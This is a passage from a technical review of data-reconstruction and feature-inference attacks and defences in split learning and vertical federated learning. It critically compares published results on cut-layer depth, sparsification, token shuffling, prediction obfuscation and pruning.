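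The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the server having no prior information. A server that knows the client has handwritten digits can immediately reject most choices of *U*, because a digit with its pixels shuffled no longer looks like a digit. The hijacking attacker had a dataset of digit images, so the proof doesn't explain why the attack failed. The attack's training broke down, and a better method of matching the two sets of activations might succeed. The test did not include FORA or SDAR, which are both designed to do that matching.

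Semenov and colleagues also mention vision transformers as networks with early dense layers. These layers do not protect images when the weights are public, since Lei and colleagues reconstructed detailed images from such transformers.

### What known pairs reveal

Known pairs of images and activations undermine the argument even if the server has no other information about the data. Suppose the server knows some of the images, *X*<sub>k</sub>, and their activations, *Z*<sub>k</sub>. An alternative dataset *XU* is now possible only if it agrees with the known images, so *U* must satisfy

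*X*<sub>k</sub>*U* = *X*<sub>k</sub>.

Each known image that is not a combination of the others removes one direction in which *U* can change the data. When there are as many of these images as pixels, *U* can only be the identity matrix, and the server can calculate the weights directly:

*W* = *X*<sub>k</sub><sup>−1</sup>*Z*<sub>k</sub>.

For MNIST's 28 × 28 pixel digits, this takes 784 suitable pairs, far fewer than Titcombe and colleagues used to train a decoder. The pairs must all come from the same version of the weights, so the calculation is easiest after training has ended. Fewer pairs may give a good approximation, because real images vary mostly in many fewer directions.

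If the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs and *W* loses no information, the server can then recover every later image exactly. If the layer has fewer outputs, the server, like a white-box attacker, needs a prior to fill in the missing information. *LightSplit* cites a proof by Bora and colleagues that a generative prior can allow recovery from far fewer measurements than pixels. A secret orthogonal matrix in front of the layer doesn't protect the images, because the pairs reveal the product of that matrix and the weights, which is all the server needs.

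## Recovering another party's data in vertical federated learning

Suppose a bank wants to predict which customers will miss a loan payment, and a shop's purchase records would help. The bank holds each customer's age, income and account history, as well as the labels, which record who missed a payment. The shop has one column per product, showing whether the customer bought it. Papers call the party with the labels the active party and the others passive parties. *CausShield* lists the risk-control system of WeBank, a Chinese online bank, among real uses of this arrangement.

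Before training, the two companies match their records, usually with a protocol that reveals only the customers they share. Training then works as in the earlier insurer example. For each batch of shared customers, the shop sends its activations to the bank, which runs the server part and sends back the gradient for those activations.

The bank holds customers' incomes and the labels, the shop holds their purchases, and neither sees the other's raw data. But the bank receives an activation for every shared customer and already knows whose it is, so it only has to infer the purchases.

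### Records the adversary can create

The bank's employees can open accounts at the shop and buy things. If the bank also lists them as its own customers, the matching step includes them, and the bank then knows both their purchases and their activations. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Partitioned Attributes* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that uses such known records, which it calls "poison data". The attacker otherwise follows the protocol.

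Zhang and colleagues express this budget as a share of all records, but the absolute number matters too. Their Purchase dataset has 197,324 records, so 1% is nearly 2,000 customers. In *URVFL*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider injected records unrealistic because any attempt would raise an alarm. An attacker could probably make a few dozen ordinary purchases without raising one, but creating 2,000 new accounts might attract attention. Known records are even harder to create when the other party is a clinic that holds scans, though an attacker could also intercept some of the victim's inputs.

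### Static and adaptive decoders

The bank trains a decoder on the known pairs and applies it to everyone else's activations. Unlike in split inference, the client part changes after every batch, so Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of decoder. A static decoder uses pairs from a single round of training and attacks only that round. An adaptive decoder keeps training on new pairs as they arrive, so what it learned from earlier versions of the client part has to carry over to later ones. "Adaptive" here doesn't mean that the attacker has adjusted to a defence.

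Most tests involved two parties, and the attacker ran the server part and held half the columns. On Purchase, it tried to infer 300 yes-or-no columns. On COCO-QA, a dataset of questions about photographs, one party held the photographs and the other held the questions. The attacker tried to infer which of 90 kinds of object each photograph contained, so this was attribute inference, not image reconstruction.

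With less than 1% of the Purchase records, the attack reached a recall above 0.9, meaning it found over 90% of the "yes" entries. On COCO-QA, recall was nearly 0.5 with 5% of the records, or almost 4,000 photographs. Recall can overstate an attack's accuracy, because a decoder that always answered "yes" would score 1. The Purchase decoder didn't do this, since it got only 5% to 7% of all entries wrong in a three-party test with 1% of records known.

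The adaptive decoder usually did better because it had more pairs, and its lead shrank as the share of known records grew. Larger batches also helped slightly. In Adult, a census dataset, the attacker inferred one column with 15 possible values, so random guesses would be wrong 93% of the time.

| Batch size | 32 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, static: recall | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
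| Purchase, adaptive: recall | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Adult, static: error rate | 1.30% | 1.31% | 1.10% |
| Adult, adaptive: error rate | 1.93% | 1.85% | 1.60% |

With 5% of records known, a batch of 32 contains one or two of them and a batch of 256 about 13, so larger batches provide more known pairs from the same version of the client part. On Adult, the static decoder outperformed the adaptive one, perhaps because the batches differed too much for the adaptive decoder to apply what it had learned from earlier batches.

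### Every round is a separate release

Each pass through the data produces a new activation for the same customer, and the bank can keep them all. Two activations together may identify a record that neither identifies alone. In the earlier three-pixel example, the client part turned (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) into two sums, 0.8 and 1.0, which many other inputs would also produce. Suppose a training step changes one weight, so that the first output becomes the first value plus 1.1 times the third. The client now sends 0.86 instead of 0.8. An attacker who knows both sets of weights can subtract 0.8 from 0.86 to get 0.06, which is a tenth of the third value, and then calculate all three values exactly.

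Leakage also varies during training. On Purchase, the static attack became slightly less accurate towards the end, so testing only the finished network would have missed the rounds that leaked most. Zhang and colleagues therefore score a whole training run by its least private round.

### Protecting an activation before sending it

An obvious defence is to train the client part both to reduce the task error and to make a simulated decoder fail. In what Zhang and colleagues call the naive version, the shop updates the client part for both goals when the bank's gradient comes back. The shop has already sent its activations by then, so the protection is always one step late.

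The basic version of the defence moves the privacy update to before the release. But the shop can't see how this update affects the joint predictions, and the update may destroy information the bank needs. At the most private settings, the naive defence lowered accuracy by 23.84 points on COCO-QA, and the basic version lowered it by 12.36 points on Purchase.

The final version uses forward-backward splitting, a method for minimising the sum of two functions by alternating between them. The forward step is an ordinary gradient step that reduces the task error and gives weights *θ*. The backward step then looks for nearby weights *w* that leak less, by minimising

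*τ g*(*w*) + ½‖*w* − *θ*‖²,

where *g* is large when the simulated decoder reconstructs well. The second term keeps the client part close to the version that was good at the task. As an illustration with a single weight, let *θ* = 2 and *g*(*w*) = *w*². The solution is 2/(1 + 2*τ*), which is 1.67 for *τ* = 0.1 and 1 for *τ* = 0.5. A larger *τ* therefore buys more privacy by moving further from *θ*. Zhang and colleagues let the training adjust this balance automatically.

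In each round, the shop does the following:

1. Train the simulated decoder on all of its own records and their current activations.
2. Adjust the client part so that this decoder fails, while staying near *θ*, and repeat both steps several times.
3. Send the activations from the adjusted client part.
4. Use the bank's gradient to take the next forward step.

The simulated decoder trains on every record, while the real attacker has a few per cent of them. The method has a convergence proof only for convex problems. Training a neural network is not convex, but it was stable in the experiments.

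Average accuracy fell by 0.21 points on Adult, 0.45 on Purchase, 0.69 on Credit (a table of card transactions) and 3.38 on COCO-QA. Zhang and colleagues report that the remaining leakage is around halfway between the levels for no defence and random guessing. Their three-party test on Purchase, with two victims, is roughly consistent with this if random guessing means a 50% error rate.

| Defence | Task accuracy | Attack error, first victim | Attack error, second victim |
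|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic | 87.9% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Forward-backward splitting | 88.8% | 30.7% | 31.2% |

Here the splitting method gained less than one point of accuracy over the basic defence for about the same protection. Some of the other results also fall short of "halfway". On Adult, the defence raised the attacker's error from under 2% to about 25%, a quarter of the way to the 93% of random guessing. On COCO-QA, the attack on the defended system still had a recall of 0.48 to 0.50 for the first 30 objects, about the same as the undefended recall for all 90, although those 30 may have been easier to detect. The evidence that this defence protects photographs is therefore weak.

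### Pictures divided between parties

Most image experiments in this setting give each party part of every picture, so the attacker's own part can help it guess the rest. For example, an attacker with the left half of a face can mirror it to get a passable right half without using any activation. An evaluator therefore needs a baseline attack that uses only the attacker's own part of the data, and should attribute to the activation only what an attack recovers beyond that baseline.

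*UIFV* (2024) trains a decoder on the victim's activations in four black-box settings, without using gradients or the client part's weights. When Yao and colleagues tested attacks on pictures divided in half, those that followed the protocol, including one with injected records, did poorly compared with one in which the server tampered with training. The injected-record attack copied the client part and then searched for a matching input, so its result doesn't show how well a decoder trained directly on known pairs would do.

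Copying the client part is a threat in itself because a good copy gives the attacker nearly white-box access. Earlier defences against copying alter the activations, but *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server that follows the protocol can still copy a client part protected this way.

The passive party can also be the attacker. In *Stealing Data from Active Party in Vertical Split Learning*, Liu et al. reconstructed images held by the party with the labels. The attacker builds a model that imitates how the server part produces gradients, then uses that model to guide the reconstruction. The reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.51 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on CelebA faces. In the running example, the shop could learn about the bank's data even though the bank sends it only gradients.

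A passive party has no labels, so it can't use many of the defences that might protect its images. *CausShield* doesn't need labels. It makes altered copies of each image, for example with different backgrounds or lighting, then trains the client to keep the features that stay the same across the copies and sends only the top half of them. The table compares how *CausShield* and InvL, which adds noise adjusted to the client's part of the network, perform against a server that tampers with training. Without a defence, accuracy was 71.8% on CIFAR-10 and 63.3% on ImageNet.

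| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MSE | SSIM | ImageNet accuracy | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvL, low noise | 70.8% | 0.029 | 0.534 | 59.2% | 0.014 | 0.606 |
| InvL, high noise | 58.3% | 0.053 | 0.304 | 49.0% | 0.030 | 0.397 |
| *CausShield* | 69.2% | 0.069 | 0.415 | 58.5% | 0.070 | 0.410 |

*CausShield* produced the largest pixel error and kept most of the accuracy, but heavy noise degraded the reconstructions more as measured by SSIM. In the paper, a defence succeeds if the MSE exceeds 0.025. InvL with low noise meets this threshold on CIFAR-10, although its reconstructions have an SSIM of 0.534 and so retain a good deal of the image's structure.

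The paper also offers a proof that sending only task-relevant features prevents accurate reconstruction. The proof relies on people or objects of the same class sharing those features, so it gives little assurance of privacy for face recognition, where each class is one person.

In *OPUS-VFL* (Madabushi, Khan and colleagues, 2025), each client chooses how much noise to add to its activations, and the server pays the client according to its contribution, privacy and computing costs. The method raised reconstruction error by over 30% on image datasets, but a 30% increase in MSE lowers PSNR by only 1.1 dB.

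### What the final predictions reveal

Even if the shop and the bank encrypt every activation and the bank learns only the final scores, those scores can reveal the other party's columns, as Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*. Their attack assumes an attacker that has its own columns and knows the trained joint model, which a bank may need to explain its decisions.

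The simplest case is logistic regression with *c* classes. The model computes a weighted sum *z*<sub>k</sub> of the columns for each class *k* and converts the sums to scores *v*<sub>k</sub> that add up to 1. The conversion hides the sums but not their differences:

ln *v*<sub>k</sub> − ln *v*<sub>k+1</sub> = *z*<sub>k</sub> − *z*<sub>k+1</sub>.

This gives *c* − 1 linear equations. If the other party has at most *c* − 1 columns and the equations are independent, the attacker can solve exactly for the values in those columns.

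In Luo and colleagues' example, a bank knows that a customer is 25 and has an income of 2,000. A financial technology company holds the customer's deposit, *d*, and number of online purchases, *s*. The model returns scores of 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049 for three classes. After putting in the weights and its own two values, the bank has

0.0003*d* + 0.01*s* = 2.434,
−0.0002*d* + 0.03*s* = −1.511.

The solution is a deposit of about 8,012 and 3.05 purchases, compared with true values of 8,000 and 3. The errors come from rounding. On a real dataset with 11 classes, the attack recovered up to ten unknown columns with no error.

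Ten classes give only nine equations, far too few to solve for the 392 pixels in half of a 28 × 28 digit. For such cases, and for neural networks, Luo and colleagues collect many predictions and train a generator that guesses the missing columns from the attacker's own columns and some random numbers. The attacker runs each guess through the joint model and adjusts the generator until the scores match the real ones. The attacker needs no examples of the victim's data, because the generator learns how the columns relate to each other from the scores.

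On a bank-marketing dataset with 40% of the columns missing, the generator's MSE was 0.122, against 0.246 for random guessing. Always answering 0.5 would have been a stronger baseline, with an MSE of roughly 0.16 to 0.18, since the columns ranged from 0 to 1. Without the attacker's own columns as input, the generator's MSE was 0.171, so it learned almost nothing. The attack works mainly on columns that correlate with those the attacker already has.

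Rounding the scores to one decimal place stopped the equation-solving attack but hardly affected the generator-based one. Luo and colleagues also suggest checking before the collaboration that each party contributes at least as many columns as there are classes, and removing columns that correlate strongly with another party's.

### PRIVEE and repeated queries

Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVEE*, hide the size of the scores but keep their order. A trusted coordinator receives each party's output, computes the *K* class scores and releases an altered version of each score *c*<sub>j</sub>:

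*p*<sub>j</sub> = *c*<sub>j</sub>(1 + *σu*<sub>j</sub>) − 2/*K*.

Here *σ* sets the strength of the change and *u*<sub>j</sub> is a random number between 0 and 1. The coordinator divides that range into *K* equal intervals and draws *u*<sub>j</sub> from a higher interval for a higher score. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the predicted class doesn't change. In the weakest attack setting, PRIVEE raised the generator attack's MSE from 0.06 to 19.1 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 11.5 on CIFAR-10.

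Those errors are too large to be evidence of privacy. On the usual pixel scales, guessing the average image every time gives an MSE of about 1 or less. An error of 19 means the attack broke down, most likely because it tried to match altered scores as if they were real.

An attacker who knows the method would first undo it. The released order reveals which interval each *u*<sub>j</sub> came from, so the attacker can use Madabushi and colleagues' formulas to calculate a range for each original score. With ten classes and the strength used in many of their tests (*σ* of about 4.8), the upper end of the range for the top score is only 9% above the lower end. Rounding scores to one decimal place barely affected Luo and colleagues' generator, so it would probably still work on scores recovered this way.

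Repeated queries narrow the range further. The coordinator draws new random numbers each time, so a bank that asks about the same customer *T* times can keep the lowest released value. That value comes from the smallest *u*<sub>j</sub>, which approaches the known lower bound of its interval as *T* grows. Madabushi and colleagues prove that the expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/(*T* + 1), and simulations on one MNIST input and one CIFAR-10 input matched this rate.

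In the two-class example, the true score is 0.2 and *σ* is 1. Three queries return −0.72, −0.78 and −0.74. The attacker adds 2/*K* = 1 to the lowest value and estimates 0.22. The same formulas give an expected error of 0.05 after one query, 0.025 after three and 0.001 after 99.

Madabushi and colleagues therefore recommend a query budget. The chance of an estimate within *δ* of the true score is

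1 − (1 − *κδ*)<sup>T</sup>,

where *κ* depends on the score, its rank and the strength of the change. In the example *κ* is 10. To keep the chance of coming within 0.01 below one half, the coordinator can answer six queries about that customer but not seven. If the coordinator returned the same altered scores each time, repeated queries would give the bank no lower values to choose from, as long as the customer's data had not changed.

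PRIVEE offers no protection if the coordinator is dishonest or colludes with the bank. It also protects only the scores, so the decoder attack still works in an ordinary system where the bank receives the shop's activations.

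## Choosing the cut layer and reducing what is sent

Before adding any dedicated defence, a designer can run more layers on the client or send fewer of the values it outputs. Papers often count both as privacy protection, and sending less also saves bandwidth. Both reduce leakage, but usually by much less than early tests suggested.

### What a deeper cut costs

In the smile detector, the client's work grows quickly with depth. The table counts the multiplications in each possible client part.

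| Cut after | Multiplications on the client | Share of the whole network | Numbers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 3.5 million | 9% | 32,768 |
| Block 2 | 22.4 million | 54% | 16,384 |
| Block 3 | 41.3 million | over 99.9% | 8,192 |

Moving the cut from block 1 to block 2 halves the data sent but gives the client more than six times as much work. If the cut is after block 3, the server has almost nothing left to compute, so there is little reason to split the network.

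The position of the cut does not affect accuracy. Liwang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Rolling-Horizon Optimization*, compared split and whole versions of four networks and got the same predictions. They also divided networks between two Raspberry Pi computers. Early cuts were slow because the activations to be sent were large, and late cuts were slow because the first computer had too much to compute. For ResNet-18, the middle layers gave the best balance. Using more of a computer's processor cores with four parallel processes ran ResNet-18 only 2.1 times as fast as one process.

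Shallow cuts also use less battery power. In measurements reported in *P3SL* (2025), deeper cuts reduced the energy used for communication but increased the energy used for computing, and the device's total consumption rose. *Privacy Partitioning* mentions another drawback of deeper cuts: the model's owner has to put more of a possibly secret network on other people's devices.

### How leakage changes with depth

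*Privacy Partitioning* was an early test of whether a deeper cut improves privacy. The researchers trained a network to recognise 34 people in LFW, a collection of face photographs from the web, and cut it after each of its three pooling layers. Their decoders produced worse reconstructions at each deeper cut. They then ran a face detector and a gender classifier on reconstructions of 474 test photographs.

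| Cut after | Faces detected | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1st pooling layer | 459 | 414 |
| 2nd pooling layer | 448 | 408 |
| 3rd pooling layer | 309 | 283 |

Even at the deepest cut, the detector found a face in 65% of the reconstructions. The classifier got the gender right for 92% of those faces, slightly more than at the shallower cuts. This is weak evidence of a gender leak because the people with the most photographs in LFW are mostly men, so always answering "male" might have been about as accurate.

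The same paper shows how much such results depend on the decoder. Eight decoders reconstructed images from the same activation of an undefended digit classifier, with SSIM ranging from 0.51 to 0.83. A drop in reconstruction quality at a deeper cut may therefore reflect the decoder's limits more than any information the network has discarded.

The Raspberry Pi study has a similar problem. Liwang and colleagues used a gradient search to reconstruct ten CIFAR-10 images from ResNet-18, which has four stages of layers after its first convolution. The activation distance in this table is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so the original image would score 0.

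| Cut after | Activation distance | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.414 |
| Stage 1 | 0.545 | 0.060 | 0.173 |
| Stage 2 | 0.445 | 0.062 | 0.170 |
| Stage 3 | 0.481 | 0.063 | 0.190 |
| Stage 4 | 0.840 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| Class scores | 0.0009 | 0.064 | 0.132 |

Liwang and colleagues conclude that deeper activations are harder to reconstruct from. But at all four stages the search stopped far from matching the target activation, so it had missed better candidates, including the original image. The pixel error was about what an attacker would get by guessing the dataset's average colour. SSIM also rose between stages 2 and 3, although an attacker with the stage 2 activation could compute the stage 3 activation from it and do at least as well. Only the search on the class scores found a near-perfect match and still produced a poor image, as expected when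 information has been lost.

Stronger attacks have reconstructed images from much deeper layers. Dong and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs after 42 convolutional layers of a ResNet-50, and Lei and colleagues' diffusion attack worked on the last layer of CLIP. Reconstruction quality fell with depth in both cases, so a deep cut offers some protection. But the depth at which an image becomes unrecognisable has increased as attacks have improved.

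This is a problem for systems that choose the cut automatically. *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data marketplaces, tests each candidate cut by attempting to reconstruct images and accepts the cut once SSIM falls below 0.3. With Liwang and colleagues' attack, this rule would accept every cut in the table except the one after the first convolution. *P3SL* measured leakage at each depth with UnSplit, which in later tests reconstructed images well only when the client part had a single layer.

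### Sending fewer numbers

A client can also compress the activation by merging channels, rounding the values or leaving most of them out. *LightSplit* tested a trainable layer that merged channels to shrink the activation to an eighth of its original size, and the SSIM of the SDAR attack's reconstructions fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. At this shallow cut, increasing the compression alone "barely adds any additional privacy benefit".

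Top-*k* sparsification keeps the *k* largest values and drops the rest. If an activation is (0.1, 2.3, 0, 0.7, 1.9, 0.2) and *k* is 2, the client sends 2.3 and 1.9. It also has to send their positions, 2 and 5, so the server can put them back in the right places.

Hoefler and colleagues calculate the cost of each part. If the client keeps a fraction *ρ* of the entries and uses *b* bits for each value, the message takes about

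*H*(*ρ*) + *ρb* bits per entry of the original activation,

where *H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log<sub>2</sub> *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *ρ*) is the cost of the positions. Keeping 5% of the entries at 16 bits each costs 0.29 bits for the positions and 0.8 for the values, compared with 16 bits for the full activation.

The input determines which entries are largest, so their positions can reveal information about it, though engineers tend to think of them as bookkeeping. In the smile detector, the client would send 819 positions for each face, and each position identifies one filter and one place in the photograph. If a filter responds to the corner of a mouth, an entry from that filter among the top 5% suggests that there is a mouth corner at that place.

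### Positions without values

To find out which part of the message leaks, Hoefler and colleagues trained separate decoders on the positions and the values. They cut ResNet-18 after its second stage and removed 95% of the entries. For the positions-only test, they replaced every remaining value with 1. For the values-only test, they moved the real values to new random positions for each image.

The table shows their results on FaceScrub, with faces of 48 × 48 pixels. Task accuracy is how often the unchanged server part still identified the right person among 526. The message sizes follow from the formula above.

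| What the client sends | Bytes per face | Task accuracy | Decoder SSIM | Rank-1 re-identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 9,216 | 75.0% | 0.840 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 626 | 74.0% | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 165 | 63.0% | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Values in random positions | 626 | 20.0% | 0.290 | 1.1% |
| Random positions only | 165 | 18.0% | 0.276 | 0.6% |

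FaceNet, a face recogniser, selected its top match (rank 1) from a gallery containing one other photograph of each of 211 people, so random guessing would be correct 0.47% of the time.

Sparsification lowered the re-identification rate by about a third while cutting the message size by 93%, so the saving in bandwidth is a very poor guide to the gain in privacy. The positions of the retained values accounted for nearly all of the remaining leak, and adding the actual values raised the re-identification rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

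In this test, the decoder may have trained on other photographs of the same people. Hoefler and colleagues therefore trained new decoders on 60% of the people and tested them on the other 40%. From the positions alone, the right person ranked first 20.8% of the time, about 44 times chance, and was in the top five 45.3% of the time. The rates would be much lower in a gallery of millions, but 211 people is a realistic number for an office or a school.

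Hoefler and colleagues tested whether reconstruction from values alone had failed because the decoder used convolutions, which suit a grid better than unordered values. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small everyday photographs, they tried two decoders designed for such values. These had at least nine times as many parameters as the decoder for positions, but did no better than always outputting the average image.

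The positions also carry more information than where the interesting parts of the picture are. On TinyImageNet, a decoder trained on the true positions reached an SSIM of 0.428. Shuffling the channels while keeping each channel's pattern lowered this to 0.136, and shuffling places within each channel lowered it to 0.132, about the same as random positions (0.142). The decoder evidently depends on both which filter responded and where.

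The result held for three other convolutional networks and at four depths of ResNet-18. With 98% of the entries removed instead of 95%, TinyImageNet images reconstructed from 0.14 bits per entry still had an SSIM of 0.349.

### An audit that would have passed the system

Hoefler and colleagues also attacked the positions with a white-box search, the usual way to audit a system when no training data is available. On FaceScrub, the search reached an SSIM of 0.076, while the trained decoder reached 0.751. An auditor who ran only the search and applied the 0.3 threshold would have approved a system from which an attacker could identify the right person out of 211 about a quarter of the time.

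The search's objective was to raise the activation at the positions the client had sent and lower the strongest activations elsewhere. This crudely describes what the positions reveal about a face, whereas a decoder learns the connection from examples. When the client also sent the values, the same search reached 0.436. Hoefler and colleagues suggest that a better image prior or a search within a trained generator might narrow the gap.

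In the audit, the search's SSIM rose from 0.076 to 0.161 when Hoefler and colleagues scrambled blocks of the positions, and even random positions gave 0.143. Because the attack scored higher on scrambled data than on real data, its SSIM does not measure leakage.

SSIM can also overstate the danger. The decoder trained on the scrambled blocks had learned to draw a generic face, so its reconstructions reached an SSIM of 0.501, well above the threshold, but identified the right person only 1.1% of the time.

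The decoder's advantage depends on how much training data it has. On TinyImageNet, its SSIM from positions alone rose steadily from 0.173 with 100 auxiliary images to 0.414 with 100,000. Hoefler and colleagues point out that 100 images were enough to beat the search, which scored 0.059. But always answering with the average image scores about 0.145, so the decoder trained on 100 images had learned very little about individual pictures. An attacker with a pretrained image generator might need fewer auxiliary images, as FIA-Flow did with ordinary activations. The auxiliary images did not have to show the same kinds of object as the target images, since a decoder trained on one set of classes worked equally well on others.

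### Hiding the positions

Since the positions leak information about the input, a client might randomise them for every message, but the unchanged server part then fails, with an accuracy of 20% on FaceScrub. Another option is to keep the same positions for every image, so that only the values at those positions reveal anything about the input. This also worked badly with the unchanged server part. On TinyImageNet, accuracy was 11% at 3.2 bits per entry, compared with 44% for input-dependent positions at 0.47 bits. A server part retrained for fixed positions might do considerably better.

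The results also rule out a tempting shortcut. Encrypting or adding noise to the values while sending the positions openly would protect almost nothing.

### Dropping, merging and shuffling tokens

With a vision transformer, the client can also reduce or disguise the activation by dropping some tokens, merging similar ones or sending them in random order. Shuffling does not reduce accuracy, because transformer blocks treat tokens the same way in any order. Before the first block, the network adds a positional embedding to each token, a learned list of numbers that encodes its place in the image. An attacker may be able to use these embeddings to recover the original order.

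In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi first attacked ViT-B/16, a standard transformer classifier, with an ordinary convolutional decoder. Averaged over the possible cuts, the reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.700 when the tokens arrived in order and 0.246 when the client had shuffled them. Judged by this attack alone, shuffling would look like an excellent defence.

They then built an attack called SARA, which puts the tokens back in order before decoding them:

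1. A small transformer looks at all the tokens together and estimates, for each one, the probability that it came from each of the 196 places in the picture.
2. The attacker puts each token in its most likely place. If two tokens compete for a place, the one with the higher probability gets it.
3. A second transformer fills any empty places. The attacker trains it by hiding tokens at random and having it predict them from the rest.
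4. A convolutional decoder turns the completed grid into an image.

The attacker trains all three networks on auxiliary images, shuffling the tokens to create training examples for the first network. Leggio and colleagues used a quarter of the ImageNet training set, about 320,000 images.

With SARA, reconstructions from shuffled tokens were about as good as those from tokens in order, even at deep cuts. A linear classifier could identify a token's position almost perfectly in the early layers but much less accurately in deeper ones, where the transformer stayed accurate. Lei and colleagues' classifier placed only 21% of tokens correctly at the last layer of CLIP. The difference in networks may explain part of this gap, but the transformer's ability to compare tokens with one another probably also helps.

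Dropping and merging tokens gave more protection because both remove information. If the client removes 40 tokens after each of four blocks, only 36 of the 196 remain. Leggio and colleagues chose how many to remove using an index that weights accuracy at 0.7 and the loss of reconstruction quality at 0.3. At the best settings, accuracy stayed close to the original, but reconstructions from ViT-B/16 became substantially worse only at the later cuts.

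The test also has a gap in one of those settings. When the client merged tokens over ten blocks of ViT-B/16, the best setting left only the class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image for classification. SARA does not use this token, so it had no input. A real attacker could train a classifier on the class token to infer sex or age, or use it to guide an image generator.

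Depth offered even less protection in MAE-B/16. It has the same architecture as ViT-B/16, but its developers trained most of it as a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches of images. With shuffled tokens, SARA's reconstructions were nearly as good at deep cuts as at shallow ones. With dropped or merged tokens, SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every cut. These results are unsurprising because masked training favors features that retain the information needed to reconstruct an image. The training method may therefore matter as much as the choice of cut layer.

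### Removing the position marks

Leggio and colleagues' defence removes the positional embeddings from the client part, so the tokens no longer carry explicit information about their positions. This changes the activations, and the server part would process them incorrectly. The defender therefore retrains the client part one block at a time until the unchanged server part gives nearly the same outputs as before. The training images need no labels because the original network's outputs serve as the targets.

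The defence is useful only if the client also shuffles, drops or merges tokens, because an attacker who receives the tokens in their usual order already knows their positions. In a stricter version, the defender also trains a position predictor and trains the client part to make it fail. The table shows the results with shuffling, after Leggio and colleagues retrained SARA against the defended networks.

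| Network | Cut after block | SSIM | Accuracy | SSIM, with opponent | Accuracy, with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 2 | 0.370 | 78.3% | 0.290 | 71.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 8 | 0.355 | 81.3% | 0.211 | 68.4% |
| MAE-B/16 | 2 | 0.384 | 62.6% | 0.355 | 63.7% |
| MAE-B/16 | 8 | 0.501 | 72.0% | 0.377 | 71.0% |

The simple version works well for ViT-B/16. It is less convincing for MAE-B/16, where the SSIM is still high at block 8 (0.501). The defence must also have lowered MAE-B/16's accuracy by at least nine percentage points at block 2, because an undefended network is equally accurate wherever the client cuts it. Leggio and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss of accuracy as small. The opponent helped MAE-B/16 with little loss of accuracy, but it lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 6 to 13 points, and training became unstable at block 10.

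Shuffling the tokens hides their order but not their contents. The server can still classify the image from the shuffled tokens, so an attacker can train a classifier on them to predict sex or race. Some private details, such as a badge or a few printed words, may also fit within one or two patches. ImageNet scores do not measure either risk.

### Pruning channels and layers

Pruning can be more selective than keeping the largest values. *DISCO* (Singh, Chopra and colleagues, 2020) trains a small network to choose which channels to remove from each image's activation. This pruning network scores every channel, and the client sets the rejected ones to zero. The pruning network is trained to keep the task accurate while making a simulated attacker fail. The client's part of the model is trained only for the task.

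Removing a channel hides little if the other channels contain the same parts of the image. Singh and colleagues therefore added a step before the client's part of the network that divides the image into tiles and gives each tile its own channel. Removing a channel later should remove a part of the image that no other channel contains.

Attackers who adapt to DISCO can get around much of its protection, as Lei and colleagues showed with a search and Perera and colleagues with a flow-matching decoder. The choice of channels also depends on the image, so it is another kind of position information. With 64 channels, this choice carries at most 64 bits, far too few for a detailed picture but possibly enough to reveal a person's sex.

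*PATROL* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses pruning so that a device can run more of the network's layers before sending its output. In its example, a street camera helps a server recognise the same vehicle in different places without revealing who is driving. The driver was recognisable in the reconstructed image when the camera ran two of ResNet-18's four blocks, but hard to identify when it ran all four. PATROL prunes the four blocks until they have about as many parameters as the original two.

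To decide what to remove, the defender multiplies the output of each channel or block by a trainable number *m*<sub>i</sub> and minimises

*L* + *λ*<sub>1</sub>‖*m*‖<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>‖*m*‖<sub>2</sub>,

where *L* is the task error. The penalties push the multipliers towards zero, and the defender deletes the parts whose multipliers end up below a threshold. Training also includes a simulated attacker and a penalty on the client part's Lipschitz constant *k*, the most by which it can magnify the difference between two images. For any two images,

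‖*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>‖ ≥ ‖*f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) − *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>)‖ / *k*.

With a small *k*, even a slight mismatch between activations means a large error in the image. The penalty therefore helps only if something, such as noise or rounding, limits how precisely the attacker can match the activation. A small *k* alone does not protect the image, because dividing every activation by 100 would also divide *k* by 100, and the attacker could multiply by 100 again.

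On VeriWild, a vehicle dataset, PATROL made the client part 66.7% smaller and lowered accuracy by 3.1%. The attack's PSNR fell by 11.9% and its SSIM by 10.9%. On a second dataset, VeRi, the client part shrank by about 92%, accuracy fell by 12.7%, and the attack's PSNR and SSIM fell by 21.5% and 20.1%. Percentage changes in PSNR are hard to interpret. For a 20 dB reconstruction, an 11.9% drop would be 2.4 dB, or about 70% more squared error, which might or might not hide a driver's face. The attacker in this design doesn't have the client part's weights, but someone who obtained a camera could extract them.

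Pruning that ignores privacy is an even weaker defense. Samragh and colleagues found that adversarial training balanced task accuracy and hiding an attribute better than ordinary pruning did.

### Checks before counting compression as protection

A designer who wants to claim that a compressed activation is more private can add these checks to the usual controls for a reconstruction test:

- **Attack each part of the message.** Record exactly what the client sends, including positions, channel masks and class tokens. Train a decoder and an attribute classifier on each part alone, and then on the whole message.
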